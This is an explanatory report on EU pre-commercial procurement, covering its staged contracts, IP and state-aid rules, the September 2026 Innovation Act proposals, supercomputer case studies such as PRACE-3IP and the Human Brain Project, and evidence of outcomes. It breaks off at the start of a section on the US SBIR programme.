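# Pre-commercial procurement as an instrument for steering frontier technologies

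## How pre-commercial procurement works

Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) is a way for a public body to buy research and development. The body describes a problem that no product on the market solves, pays several competing suppliers to work on it at the same time, and reviews their work in stages, keeping only the best suppliers after each one. The contracts stop at prototypes and a small test series. To buy the finished product in quantity, the body holds a new competition, which other firms may enter. The European Commission set out the method in a December 2007 policy paper, and European public bodies have since used it for hospital equipment, supercomputers and emergency radio networks. Governments have applied similar methods to spaceflight, carbon capture and, more recently, AI.

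PCP appeals to anyone who hopes to steer a technology because customers test prototypes instead of choosing among finished products. At that stage it is "still possible to influence industry roadmaps and upcoming standards", according to the European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007). Whether buyers change a technology's course this way, or pay for work that firms would have done anyway, varies from case to case.

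### From a need to a field test

Between 2014 and 2016, a group of Danish regions and hospitals ran a PCP to find a better way to kill germs than the market offered. The Danish startup Blue Ocean Robotics used the PCP to develop a robot that kills 99% of viruses and bacteria within ten minutes, according to Bos's *Legal aspects of EU calls supporting PCP*, a set of slides from the Commission's research department. PCP suits needs like this one, where the goal is clear but the best way to meet it is not yet known.

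A public buyer talks to the market before it writes a tender. In an open market consultation, it describes its problem to firms and universities and asks what they already sell, what they are developing and how far they have got. The answers help it separate needs that require new research from those a supplier could meet by adapting or scaling up something it already has. In the second case, Bos recommends that the buyer skip the research, announce how many public bodies will buy, and wait for industry to bring a product up to the stated quality and price. The European Commission calls this "public procurement of innovative solutions". A firm that helps to define the problem has an advantage in the later competition. The Commission's *Example of a possible approach for procuring R&D services* (2007), a staff paper that accompanied its policy paper, therefore allows buyers to take advice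 only where this does not distort that competition.

The buyer next writes a functional specification, which states what a solution must achieve but not how. The hospitals might have asked for a system that kills 99% of germs on exposed surfaces within ten minutes, in a furnished ward, without harm to patients or staff. Suppliers could then use light, vapour or a chemical, in a wheeled or handheld device. It is difficult to make the specification precise enough for the buyer to compare results without fixing the solution before the research has begun. The staff paper partly addresses this by letting the specification grow more precise with each stage, as the buyer learns what is feasible.

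One call for tenders covers the whole process. Each winner signs a framework contract, which sets both sides' rights and the procedure for later reviews, and then a separate contract for each stage it reaches. The Commission's staff suggested judging bids on how well they address the problem, their technical quality and originality, and their value to society and the economy. They also suggested using the same criteria at each review.

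The first stage is design on paper. Each supplier assesses whether its idea is technically and economically feasible, and delivers a first design, an estimate of costs and benefits, and a plan for the next stage. In the second stage, the suppliers that pass the review build prototypes, and the buyer checks how far the main features meet its requirements. In the third stage, the remaining suppliers make a small first batch, which the buyer tries in real working conditions. For a disinfection machine, that means busy wards with curtains and bed frames. The buyer compares the solutions on the same tests, and the Commission advises keeping at least two suppliers to this point so that no single firm ends up with the market to itself. Where the science has already passed the design stage, a buyer can start with prototypes.

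In pre-commercial procurement, research does not include production in quantity, customising an existing product or making small improvements to it. The buyer may keep the prototypes and test units. However, under the European Commission's current guidance for buyers, *Pre-Commercial Procurement*, goods must make up less than half of the contract's total value for it to remain a services contract.

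Bos gives a model budget for a procurement of €5 million to €7 million:

| Stage | Share of budget | Suppliers | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution design | 10–15% | 4–10 | €100,000–250,000 |
| Prototyping | 30–40% | 3–6 | €500,000–750,000 |
| Development and field tests | 50–60% | 2–4 | €0.8–2.3 million |

A buyer who chose the top of every range would spend over €16 million. A buyer with €6 million could pay six suppliers €125,000 each for designs, four of them €525,000 each for prototypes, and three of those €1.05 million each for the test series and field trials. The two suppliers that leave after the design stage would together receive €250,000, about 4% of the budget. The buyer would spend more than half the money in the last stage, after seeing a working prototype from each of the three remaining suppliers.

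Suppliers bid a fixed price for their work. The public buyer pays that price even if the research fails, and the supplier covers the difference if the work costs more than planned.

A PCP does not guarantee the winning firms a sale. The buyer can use the comparative test results to write the specification for a follow-on purchase, a separate and later contract to buy the product in quantity. Firms may bid for it whether or not they took part in the PCP. The Commission kept the contracts separate so that the buyer could stop if the research failed, and so that no firm would get a large public order without competing for it. As a result, a supplier can pass every test and still have no customer. EU funding rules also favour PCP over purchasing. In the programme that Bos describes, EU money covers up to 100% of the eligible costs of a joint PCP but at most 50% of the costs of a first purchase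 of innovative products. Buyers who apply must declare an interest in deploying at least one successful solution, which is much weaker than a commitment to buy.

### Who owns the results

In what the Commission calls exclusive development, the public buyer pays the full cost and owns all the results, including patents and other intellectual property. This makes sense for a secret weapon, or for equipment that only one customer will want. In other cases, the buyer pays a high price for rights it seldom uses, and the firm that did the work cannot sell the result to others or build on it.

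In a PCP, the supplier owns the intellectual property it creates. The buyers get a free licence to the results for their own use, and they can require the supplier to license other firms on fair and reasonable terms, so that a second manufacturer can step in if the first charges too much or goes bankrupt. The European Commission's staff paper gives practical reasons for this division. Suppliers are better placed than a ministry to find other customers, and the owner of a patent has to pay to file it, maintain it and defend it in court. The buyer will also often need older technology that the supplier brought into the project, and can get it most easily if the supplier owns the new results too.

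Because the supplier keeps valuable rights to what it develops, it has to accept a lower fee. Otherwise the payment could count as state aid, meaning public money that favours particular companies, which EU law forbids unless it meets set conditions. Suppose that a firm would charge €1 million for exclusive development, and that the rights it keeps under a PCP are worth €200,000 to it after allowing for the risk of never selling anything. The buyer should then pay about €800,000. Nobody knows the value of rights to a product that does not exist yet, so the Commission relies on competition to establish it. The buyer publishes the division of rights before the tender, every firm bids on the same terms, and the winning prices are treated as evidence of the market rate.

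The buyer also has a stronger power, the call-back right, which lets it require a supplier to hand over ownership of the intellectual property if the supplier has not brought the results to market within an agreed period, or if it uses them against the public interest, including security. The buyer must first consult the supplier about what went wrong. The 2007 staff paper included only the first ground, and the second appears in the later rules for EU-funded procurements. The second is more interesting for a technology that can do harm, because it gives the buyer some influence over how the supplier behaves after the research contract has ended. But the buyer has to find out about the misuse, and it can take back only the output of the contract. The supplier keeps its staff, its know-how and the technology it brought to the contract, and a patent may not be enough to make the product without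 them.

### Why pay rivals to solve the same problem

Paying four suppliers to develop one solution makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each approach independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The buyer therefore has a 76% chance of getting at least one working solution. For *n* independent approaches that each have a chance *p* of working, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

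Each further supplier adds less: the second raises the buyer's chance of at least one success from 30% to 51%, the third to 66%, the fourth to 76%, and the fifth to 83%. But a buyer that wants competition afterwards needs two successes, and four suppliers deliver two or more only 35% of the time. Starting with eight raises that to about 74%. The Commission's staff did not give these figures, but they advised buyers to base the number of starting suppliers on the usual success rate in the field, and to ask what share of the solution's value they could afford to spend on the search.

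Splitting the procurement into stages changes that calculation, because the buyer can drop a supplier after seeing its design. A fifth supplier adds seven percentage points to the chance of getting a working solution. If that solution is worth €20 million to the buyer, the added chance is worth about €1.4 million, less than the €1.7 million it costs to carry one supplier through all three stages of the €6 million example. Committing to the fifth supplier for all three stages on the first day would therefore not be worthwhile. But its design costs only €125,000, and the buyer can review it before deciding whether to fund the next stage. This saves money only if reviewers can judge from a paper design, at least to some extent, whether the solution will work. If they can't, the buyer is in effect dropping suppliers at random and would do better to fund fewer of them for longer.

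The 76% figure holds only if the suppliers' chances of success are independent, and rival teams often fail for the same reason. They may buy the same component or rely on the same scientific result. In the hospital case, all four machines might need an empty room, on wards where nurses never have time to empty one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared assumption is false and every attempt fails, and that otherwise each attempt has an even chance. Each supplier still succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds falls to 56%, and even a hundred suppliers could not raise it above 60%. If the attempts all succeed or fail together, four suppliers give the buyer the same 30% chance as one, at four times the cost.

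A buyer gains more from the variety of the approaches it funds than from their number. A functional specification helps because it allows suppliers to propose different solutions. The award criteria in the Commission's 2007 example help less, since they score each bid separately and give no credit for differing from the others, so four excellent versions of one idea could win. The specification can also cause every supplier to fail. If it describes the wrong problem, they will all solve the wrong problem, and only the trials in real conditions are likely to reveal the mistake.

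### Grants, prizes and other ways to pay for invention

Governments have several other ways to pay for things that do not exist yet. These methods differ in who sets the goal, who loses money if the work fails, and what the government has at the end.

| Instrument | Who chooses the goal | Who bears the risk of failure | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commercial procurement | The public buyer, as a problem to solve | Shared: the buyer loses its stage payments, the supplier its overruns and its hoped-for market | Research, prototypes, test results, rights of use |
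| Grant | Usually the researcher, within the funder's theme | Mostly the funder | Published knowledge, and seldom any claim on a product |
| Prize | The sponsor, as a target | The contestants | Proof that somebody hit the target |
| Advance market commitment | The buyer, as criteria for a finished product | The developer | The product in quantity, if anyone develops it |
| Innovation partnership | The public buyer, as a need | Shared, stage by stage | Research, and then the product under the same contract |
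| Ordinary purchase | The buyer, from what is on sale | The supplier, if the goods are faulty | Finished goods |

Grants and research contracts can seem similar to a laboratory because both provide money before results. They differ in how the work is reviewed. A grant holder reports what it found, while in pre-commercial procurement (PCP) the buyer tests what each supplier made against a requirement the buyer wrote, and stops paying suppliers that fall short.

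Prizes and advance market commitments (binding promises to buy a product that meets set criteria, if someone develops it) pay only after a developer succeeds, so the public sponsor does not need to guess which approach will win. However, developers have to fund the research themselves, which favours firms that are already rich, and the sponsor has no contract that lets it ask for changes partway through. Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) pays as the work goes along and allows corrections at every stage, but unlike an advance market commitment, it does not guarantee a customer at the end. A sponsor could combine the two by using a PCP to explore the options and promising to buy from whoever passes the final tests, so long as that promise stayed open to firms outside the PCP.

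Under the EU's existing innovation partnership procedure, a public buyer develops a product with one or more partners and can then buy it from them without a new tender. Buyers have rarely used it. They awarded only 199 such contracts across the EU between 2016 and 2023, about 25 a year, according to a Commission evaluation cited in a European Law Blog analysis of the new proposals. Buying directly from the partners also denies other firms the chance to bid, even if they could make the product more cheaply.

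### The law since 2007

No EU law sets out a general procedure for PCP. PCP relies on an exemption from the procurement directives, the EU laws on how public bodies must hold tenders. The directives cover research services only if the buyer pays the whole cost and the benefits go exclusively to the buyer for use in its own affairs. In a PCP, suppliers keep their intellectual property and the results spread to others, so the benefits are not exclusive to the buyer and the directives do not apply. The 2007 policy paper, a type of document the EU calls a Communication, pointed out this exemption and described a procedure that would qualify for it.

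A buyer outside the directives must still follow the basic principles of the EU treaties, above all equal treatment and transparency, and comply with the ban on state aid. If it overpays, the supplier may have to return the money.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, member governments open many of their tenders to one another's firms, but the EU and the other main parties left research services out. A European buyer may therefore favour European bidders in a PCP, or insist that suppliers do the work in Europe. Contracts for goods do fall under the agreement, which is one more reason to keep prototypes below half of the contract's value. In 2007 Commission staff nevertheless thought it best to accept bids from firms with head offices anywhere in the world, and to ask only that they carry out a fair part of the research in Europe.

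This arrangement is weak because it rests on guidance. The Communication is not binding, and the staff paper includes a notice that it is not binding either and that the EU's Court of Justice may take a different view. Nearly two decades later, in its memorandum introducing the *European Innovation Act* (2026), the European Commission blames the lack of common rules for legal uncertainty, differing national practices, and the rarity of joint cross-border purchases.

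### The proposals of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed two regulations, laws that would apply directly in every member state. The Public Procurement Act would replace the three existing directives. The European Innovation Act would set common rules for research procurement, including PCP.

The Innovation Act defines research procurement as the purchase of research and development up to "original development", meaning the first working version of a product. This includes limited production and ownership of prototypes but not commercial deployment. In pre-commercial procurement (PCP), a form of research procurement, the buyer shares risks and benefits with suppliers on market terms, and several suppliers compete through successive phases. According to the European Law Blog, the rules would apply to contracts worth at least €216,000, or €432,000 where an innovation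 agency buys on its own mandate. *The European Innovation Act*, by Evroux and Fuinhas, gives €207,000 and €1 million instead. The blog's figures appear to be current, because they match the thresholds that Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* reports for the companion Act, while €207,000 is the amount printed in the 2014 directive, which the Commission adjusts every two years.

Much of the 2007 guidance would become binding. Buyers would have to consult the market first and state their need as a problem, in functional or performance terms. Contractors would own the intellectual property they create, subject to obligations and exceptions. According to Evroux and Fuinhas, criteria that reward innovation would carry at least 15% of the weight when buyers choose bids. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* explains that buyers with good reason could depart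 from supplier ownership or from competition in phases, but the contract would then count as another kind of research procurement, not PCP. Defence buyers could ignore the rules for military or sensitive security purchases.

The proposal is less open to foreign bidders than the 2007 approach. Only firms from the EU and from countries whose agreements with it cover research procurement could take part. Those countries are currently the other members of the European Economic Area (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and the Western Balkans. Suppliers would have to do at least half of the research in the EU or those countries. If too few suitable firms came forward, or the costs became disproportionate, a buyer could also admit firms from countries that have a general procurement agreement with the EU. American and British companies could take part only under this exception.

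Research makes up 0.6% of public procurement in the EU, compared with 3.5% in the United States and 5% in South Korea. According to the memorandum, raising the European share to 3% would increase annual spending on research procurement from €17.28 billion to €86.4 billion. The 3% figure comes from a Commission expert group, which argued in its *innovation procurement uptake report* (2025) that new products find enough early adopters only if innovation makes up 20% of public procurement, with 17 percentage points for buying innovative products and 3 for research.

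Some of the estimates are high. The euro amounts imply total public purchasing of €2.88 trillion, but Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) reports the Commission's figure for the Procurement Act as about €2.5 trillion, or 15% of the EU's economic output. Raising the share from 0.6% to 3% of that total would add 0.36% of output, well below the "around 0,5%" in the memorandum. The comparison with the United States also needs care. By the European Commission's count at the time, defence and space agencies placed 90.6% of American federal research purchases in 2004, and the Innovation Act would let defence follow its own approach.

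Together, the two Acts would give a buyer two ways to procure a product that is not yet on the market. The European Law Blog gives the example of a town that wants 200 zero-emission vehicles with features nobody sells. Under the Innovation Act, the town could buy only the development of prototypes and hold a separate tender for the fleet later. Under the Procurement Act's new innovation procedure, which succeeds the innovation partnership, it could cover development, testing and the possible purchase of all 200 vehicles in one process. The buyer would start from a societal challenge, test and validate the proposals, and award the supply contract directly to a successful firm up to five years after deciding that the solution works. This would give suppliers a clearer prospect of a sale than a PCP can, but a rival that offered a better vehicle in the fourth year would have no right to compete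 for the order.

The proposals would also change how contracts are divided between the regimes. The division now depends on who benefits from the research and who pays for it. It would instead depend on whether the contract contains only research services, which is easier to check. But the Procurement Act excludes research-only contracts on the assumption that the Innovation Act will cover them. If only the Procurement Act became law, even the research services that the directives cover now would fall under no EU procurement rules.

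Neither proposal is close to adoption. Both were due before ministers at the Council meeting of 3 and 4 December 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) records a debate on the Procurement Act on the first day. A week earlier, according to Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), the European Parliament had not yet named the member who will lead its work on the Act, and the Council's technical talks were only starting. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that the institutions aim to conclude negotiations on it by the end of 2027. Until new rules take effect, a public body running a PCP relies on the 2007 Communication and its own lawyers' reading of the two conditions.

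## Supercomputers and the European Union's record

Five European supercomputing organisations were the first to use PCP for computers: CINECA in Italy, CSC in Finland, EPCC in the United Kingdom, GENCI in France and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. All belonged to the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), which gives scientists access to the continent's largest machines. Their problem was the amount of electricity that supercomputers use. In June 2013 the world's most efficient supercomputer performed 3.2 billion calculations a second for each watt it drew (3.2 gigaflops per watt). At that rate an exascale machine, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, would draw 312.5 megawatts, and its electricity would cost about €300 million a year, according to *Technical Specifications for the PCP and for Phase 1* (Pleiter, Richter and Parsons, 2013).

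### Energy-efficient machines: PRACE-3IP

The procurement, named PRACE-3IP after the project that ran it, had a budget of €9 million. In September 2012 the buyers showed vendors a first wish list, which included at least 4 gigaflops per watt, liquid cooling, a new kind of fast storage, and a petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) from a single rack. The vendors replied that the budget was small for so many features and advised the buyers to pick a few. Some also pointed out that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had set much more ambitious efficiency targets.

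The buyers then rewrote the specification. The final version let each supplier choose which part of the machine to improve, such as the processors, storage or cooling, and set its own minimum improvement in its bid. Each finalist had to deliver a complete pilot machine with a peak speed of at least one petaflop and a design that could scale to 100 petaflops. The pilot also had to record the whole machine's energy use at least every ten seconds. This is close to a textbook functional specification, but the buyers dropped their own efficiency figure, so a cautious supplier could promise little improvement and still pass.

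Suppliers had to run four scientific programs that PRACE's users relied on every day, as well as LINPACK, the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. They could change no more than 10% of the lines of code. Each program had to finish at least as fast as on PRACE's 2013 machines, so suppliers could not save energy simply by slowing the processors down. The 2013 baseline was the weak point, because the pilots were due in 2016, and by then almost any new machine would use less energy than a 2013 one, regardless of who had paid for the research.

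Five firms won first-stage contracts, according to CINECA's *PRACE PCP "Whole System Design for Energy Efficient HPC"*: Bull (a French firm that is part of Atos), E4 Computer Engineering, Eurotech, Megware and Maxeler. Four finished the stage in March 2015, and the buyers invited all four to compete for three prototype contracts, according to CINECA's *PRACE completes phase I of Pre-Commercial Procurement* (2015). Bull, E4 and Maxeler won the final stage. If the buyers funded all three planned prototypes, the review after the second stage eliminated no firms.

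The pilots arrived in 2017. Atos used Intel's Xeon Phi processors, known as Knights Landing, and its machine reached 512 teraflops, about half the petaflop the buyers had specified. Maxeler used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. E4 built a machine called D.A.V.I.D.E. It had worked with ARM processors in the first two stages (Abu Ahmad, Bartolini and colleagues, 2023, *Design of an Energy Aware peta-flops Class High Performance Cluster*). For the pilot it switched to IBM processors and NVIDIA's P100 graphics chips, because ARM did not support the best accelerators and its software was less mature.

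E4 could buy those chips, the network and most of the cooling system on the market. Its own contribution was largely measuring and managing power. A small computer in each node sampled the power draw more than a thousand times a second. Software predicted each new job's power use from past jobs, and the scheduler started a job only if the whole machine would stay under the operator's limit. PRACE's testers took a similar view of the Atos and E4 pilots in *Performance and energy metrics on PCP systems*. They considered the energy software the innovation because the pilots' processors were becoming common in supercomputing.

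The testers had little time because they got access to the machines between 1 September and 2 November 2017, not between June and August as they had expected. The energy tools came weeks later and failed for part of December. The testers produced no useful results for Maxeler's machine, the only one with an unusual processor.

Several other owners bought the same NVIDIA chip without a PCP, so their machines are a good comparison for the hardware. TOP500 (2016) and TOP500 (2017) give the efficiency of those machines on LINPACK. TOP500 lists D.A.V.I.D.E. at 0.62 petaflops and 78.29 kilowatts, or about 7.9 gigaflops per watt.

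| Machine | Date | Bought through a PCP? | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient machine in the world | June 2013 | No | 3.2 |
| NVIDIA's DGX SaturnV | November 2016 | No | 9.5 |
| Piz Daint, Switzerland | November 2016 | No | 7.5 |
| D.A.V.I.D.E., Italy | 2017 | Yes | 7.9 |
| TSUBAME3.0, Japan | June 2017 | No | 14.1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because D.A.V.I.D.E. entered the list before E4 had fitted its liquid cooling. LINPACK also resembles few real programs, as the PRACE buyers had complained. PRACE's *Evaluation of Accelerated and Non-accelerated Benchmarks* (2019) compared the energy each machine needed to finish the same scientific tasks. D.A.V.I.D.E. did somewhat better than the Atos pilot, but Piz Daint was still clearly more efficient than either.

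PRACE called the procurement "a resounding success" but drew a more modest technical conclusion, that a supercomputer can use less energy if its owner accepts that it will be harder to use or will suit fewer kinds of program. PRACE also thought that power limits and energy-aware scheduling had shown promise.

### Interactive machines for the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European research programme that aimed to simulate a whole human brain, cell by cell. On most supercomputers, a scientist submits a job, waits hours or days, and looks at the output. The brain researchers wanted to watch and change a simulation while it ran, and they needed far more memory than existing machines had. They chose to run their own pre-commercial procurement (PCP), outside the EU's funding calls for the instrument. According to insideHPC's *Human Brain Project Seeks HPC Proposals*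 (2014), Jülich was to build the final machine in stages over a decade, up to exascale.

Cray, a group of Dell, ParTec and Extoll, and a group of IBM and NVIDIA won first-stage contracts in 2014, according to insideHPC's *Cray, Dell, Extoll, IBM & Nvidia to Develop Pilots for Human Brain Project* (2014). Cray and the IBM group reached the final stage. The Commission official Lieve Bos reviews the Human Brain Project's procurement and the other EU-funded ones in *Update on results from completed and ongoing FP7 and Horizon 2020 funded Pre-Commercial Procurements*. Her slides do not give the budget for the Human Brain Project's procurement, but they put EU procurements of this kind at between €450,000 and €9 million, which makes PRACE-3IP one of the largest.

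Both pilots started work at Jülich in September 2016. Cray's machine, JULIA, had Knights Landing processors and special nodes with a large amount of non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and costs less than ordinary memory. The IBM and NVIDIA machine, JURON, combined IBM processors with graphics chips that could draw a simulation as it ran. According to R&D World, Cray's first step in working out how people would share its machine was to have them book time slots, as they would for any other large scientific instrument.

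Jülich's scientists tested the pilots with NEST, a program that simulates networks of nerve cells, and planned to review the results in early 2017. Bos reports that both suppliers completed the final stage and that brain researchers used the machines widely, but gives no speeds, response times or memory figures. An outsider therefore cannot tell which design performed better, or how either compared with an ordinary machine.

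PRACE wanted energy-efficient supercomputers and the Human Brain Project wanted interactive ones, but their finalists used much the same hardware. Four of the five pilots used either Intel's Knights Landing processors or IBM processors with NVIDIA graphics chips. The suppliers adapted these chips, which Intel, IBM and NVIDIA had developed for a much larger market.

### What reached later machines

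Commission officials argue that PRACE-3IP had "clear potential for a real impact" on later purchases. The most direct test is the next purchase, PPI4HPC, in which supercomputing centres in France, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly bought three supercomputers and a storage system for about €73 million between 2018 and early 2020. According to the slides, suppliers from the PCP had already won contracts in it. Atos won two of the three supercomputers, but it was already one of ten manufacturers that together accounted for over 90% of the machines on the TOP500 list, so it may well have won without the PCP.

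The software offers better evidence. *Addressing Energy Wall for Exascale Computing* (Boyer, 2018) reports that Atos added the energy tools it had developed in the PCP to its standard supercomputer software in early 2018, and that a French centre began installing them on a working 3.5-petaflop machine. Two of these tools, BEO and BDPO, were later among the innovations in the supercomputer that Atos built for the French buyers in PPI4HPC, according to *Report on the assessment and validation of innovative solutions* (Bartolome, Cestari and colleagues, 2021). The tools thus went from a research contract to a separate, competitive purchase. Atos might have written such tools anyway, since its customers all paid for electricity, but the PCP probably sped up their development and let a public centre test them first.

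The processors had less lasting influence. Intel discontinued Knights Landing, and CINECA took D.A.V.I.D.E. out of production in January 2020. The two Atos machines in PPI4HPC used AMD processors. CINECA's new machine used a later generation of the IBM processor family it had tried in D.A.V.I.D.E., which may reflect what its staff had learned, though IBM would have offered it in any case. The PPI4HPC buyers met vendors individually before writing their requirements, and Bartolome and colleagues count it as a benefit that the requirements then fitted the vendors' roadmaps better. The Commission had promised in 2007 that PCP would let buyers influence those roadmaps, but in this case the vendors seem mostly to have influenced the buyers.

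The budgets help explain this. The efficiency of the best machine rose from 3.2 to 14.1 gigaflops per watt between June 2013 and June 2017, mainly because of new chips, and a buyer with €9 million to divide among five firms could hardly affect the design of a chip. American buyers had the money to try. Pleiter and colleagues mention a $20 million DARPA award to NVIDIA alone for research on power efficiency, and two programmes in which the US Department of Energy paid companies to develop processors, memory and storage for exascale machines. So it is not quite right to describe NVIDIA's progress as what the market would have done anyway, since the US government was also paying for it. The PRACE documents do not settle how much difference the American money made to the P100.

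The practice of measuring energy use has spread slowly. In 2013 PRACE asked for reliable readings of a whole machine's consumption. Kulkarni (2025) found that measurement methods still varied widely among European supercomputers, and that restricted access to energy counters made it hard for users to learn how much energy their own programs consumed.

The next large purchase for the Human Brain Project went to Atos, which had held no contract in the project's PCP. In January 2018 Jülich ordered a 12-petaflop machine from the company, intended partly for brain research (Feldman, 2018, *Atos Will Build Germany's Fastest Supercomputer*). Some of the software developed in the PCP was open source, so centres could install it without a tender. To obtain the PCP's other features, Jülich and centres in Switzerland, Spain, France and Italy planned a joint purchase worth €23 million, called ICEI, which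 was still under way in January 2020.

The Commission also credits PRACE-3IP with changing how European governments buy. In its view, the centres learned through the PCP to tender together and own machines jointly, and this prepared the ground for the EuroHPC joint undertaking, a body through which the EU and its member states planned to spend over €1 billion on shared supercomputers. Such an influence is plausible for PPI4HPC, which involved many of the same organisations and some of the same people. Dirk Pleiter of Jülich, for example, helped write both the 2013 specification and the 2021 evaluation. For EuroHPC, Bos's slides show only that it came after the PCP.

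### The record across all EU-funded procurements

By January 2020, 12 EU-funded PCPs had finished and 13 were running, with 167 contracts in total. The projects ranged from robots for elderly care to software that checks whether archived files are still readable. Small and medium-sized firms received 61.5% of the contract value, against an average of 29% in European public procurement. A third of the contracts went to bidders from a country with no buyer in the project, compared with 1.7% in ordinary tenders.

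Part of that gap comes from what PCP buys. Its contracts ranged from €15,000 for a design to €2.7 million for a field test, which a firm of ten people can manage, while ordinary procurement also includes motorways and hospitals. Comparing PCP with other research contracts of similar size would be fairer.

The figures on later success come from a survey that the Commission's digital department sent in April and May 2019 to every supplier and buyer from the 11 procurements that had finished under its 2007–2013 research programme. Responses came from 94% of the 66 suppliers and 98% of the 46 buyers. Among suppliers that reached the final stage, 86% had already brought at least part of their solution to market, compared with 75% at the second stage and 30% at the first. The 30% apparently covers only firms that went no further than a design, because in the six procurements for which Bos gives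 supplier numbers, about half of the starters became finalists, and if 86% of those had products, so did more than 40% of all starters.

Buyers in 55% of the projects, or six of the 11, had deployed a solution. These projects had ended between one and two and a half years earlier. "Deployed" covers several different things:

| How the buyers came to use the solution | Projects |
|---|---|
| Free open-source software | PREFORMA (digital archives), part of the Human Brain Project's |
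| Bought within the PCP itself | PRACE-3IP, THALEA (intensive care), IMAILE (e-learning) |
| Bought separately afterwards | SILVER (care robots), part of the Human Brain Project's |

Only two of the 11 procurements had led to a follow-on purchase. For PRACE-3IP, "deployed" means that the centres used the pilots they had already paid for. The five groups that had bought nothing gave reasons such as slow standard-setting, missing safety certificates or clinical trials, and delays to other systems that had to come first. Some of these groups may have bought later. Three groups, including the supercomputing centres with PPI4HPC, were preparing larger purchases.

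Some suppliers also sold their products to other customers. By 2019 suppliers in the care-robot project, from Sweden and elsewhere, had sold about 350 devices that help people eat and about 245 gloves that strengthen the wearer's grip, many of them outside the countries that had paid for the research.

None of this shows what the firms would have done without a PCP. The buyers chose the suppliers they thought most likely to succeed, and then chose again after each stage. If a buyer picks the three of ten bidders that already have investors and a half-finished product, all three could reach the market even if the PCP made no difference to them. The survey contains signs of such selection. Venture capital funds had backed 12% of the suppliers at the start of the first stage, and 28% of those that started the third. Nearly half of the small firms that had such backing by 2019 had found their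 first investor before the PCP began. Yet the Commission says its €37.4 million "leveraged" €171.5 million of later investment and grants.

The Commission also had a stake in the survey's results. Bos works in the department that ran the programme and carried out the survey, and his slides end by asking readers to spread the word. The suppliers reported on their own success by e-mail and telephone, and they had reason to hope for further contracts. The survey covered only finished procurements, so it left out one for cloud services that stopped halfway through its second stage.

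A comparison group would help, and researchers could form one from bidders that narrowly missed a contract, as economists have done with American research contracts for small firms. Rigby's *Review of Pre-commercial Procurement Approaches and Effects on Innovation* (2013) found almost no studies that compared the instrument with ordinary procurement, research grants or tax relief. The Commission paid for a comparison with ordinary procurement, described in its *Quantifying the impact of PCP in Europe* (2014), but that study ended in September 2015, before any of the 11 procurements had finished.

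### Is it really a demand-side policy?

Economists distinguish between policies that help firms invent, such as grants, and demand-side policies, which give firms a customer. The Commission presents PCP as a demand-side policy. Rigby reports that the innovation researchers Charles Edquist and Jon Mikel Zabala-Iturriagagoitia argue that it is not one, because the buyer does not buy a product. On this view, PCP is a way to fund research with closer supervision than a grant.

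Rigby keeps the demand-side label, arguing that the buyer uses public demand to decide what firms work on. The Commission's case for separating research from purchase also serves as a reply. The Commission argues that separate contracts keep the later sale open to all, are small enough for start-ups to win, and give other companies a reason to keep paying for their own research. Suppliers in the 2019 survey also asked the Commission to keep research and purchase separate, which is not surprising, since they had all won contracts under the existing rules.

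If pre-commercial procurement (PCP) creates demand, many buyers should go on to buy the resulting technology. The PRACE buyers did write their own requirements and test them on their own programs. But they also required each supplier to show that it could sell the technology outside scientific computing, as a funder would if it did not intend to be the supplier's customer. The 2019 evidence, two separate purchases from 11 procurements, favours Edquist and Zabala-Iturriagagoitia's description of what usually happened. The Commission can fairly answer that Jülich was able to order from Atos in 2018 because it had no obligation to the PCP's winners.

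### Why European buyers seldom use it

*Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025), by a European Commission expert group with members from all 27 EU countries and six others, examines what holds innovation procurement back. The group thinks the law forbids little. A few experienced buyers already use every technique it recommends. In its view, the problem is that the directives neither explain how to use these techniques nor require anyone to try them. A cautious official takes no personal risk by buying a familiar product at the lowest price.

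EU lawmakers have usually responded by adding a special procedure. They introduced the negotiated procedure and the design contest in 1993, the competitive dialogue in 2004 and the innovation partnership in 2014. The group found that these procedures had made little difference, because officials who did not want to buy anything new ignored them. Most governments had no plan or spending target for innovation, and so no budget to train their buyers. Start-ups faced other obstacles, such as turnover requirements that a young firm cannot meet.

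The group recommends that all public tenders, even routine ones, be open to new solutions by default. It also recommends a fast-track EU procedure for PCP, which is hard to reconcile with the first recommendation. If reluctant officials ignored the earlier special procedures, they can ignore this one too. The best argument for the fast-track procedure is that it would help willing buyers, who now have only the Commission's non-binding guidance.

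Legal clarity would not remove the work that pre-commercial procurement creates for buyers. Buyers in the 2019 survey complained about how many bids they had to evaluate and how many suppliers they had to manage. The PRACE buyers first met vendors in September 2012 and finished in February 2018. By then Intel was abandoning one of the two processors they had tested, and other centres had been running the second for over a year.

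## Research contracts for small firms in the United States

The United States has bought research from small firms in competitive stages since 1982, when Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Any federal agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research must reserve about 3% of it for small businesses. In 2018 eleven agencies spent $3.11 billion this way, including $1.32 billion by the Defense Department, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). American research managers must hold SBIR competitions every year, whereas European officials can avoid pre-commercial procurement (PCP) if they find it too much trouble. Economists have used the thousands of SBIR awards to measure what the contracts achieve.

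Rigby notes that SBIR is not PCP in the EU's sense, although European governments borrowed its staged competition. SBIR is open only to small firms, which for the Defense Department means those with up to 500 employees. The winner's position at the end also differs between the two.

### From feasibility study to purchase

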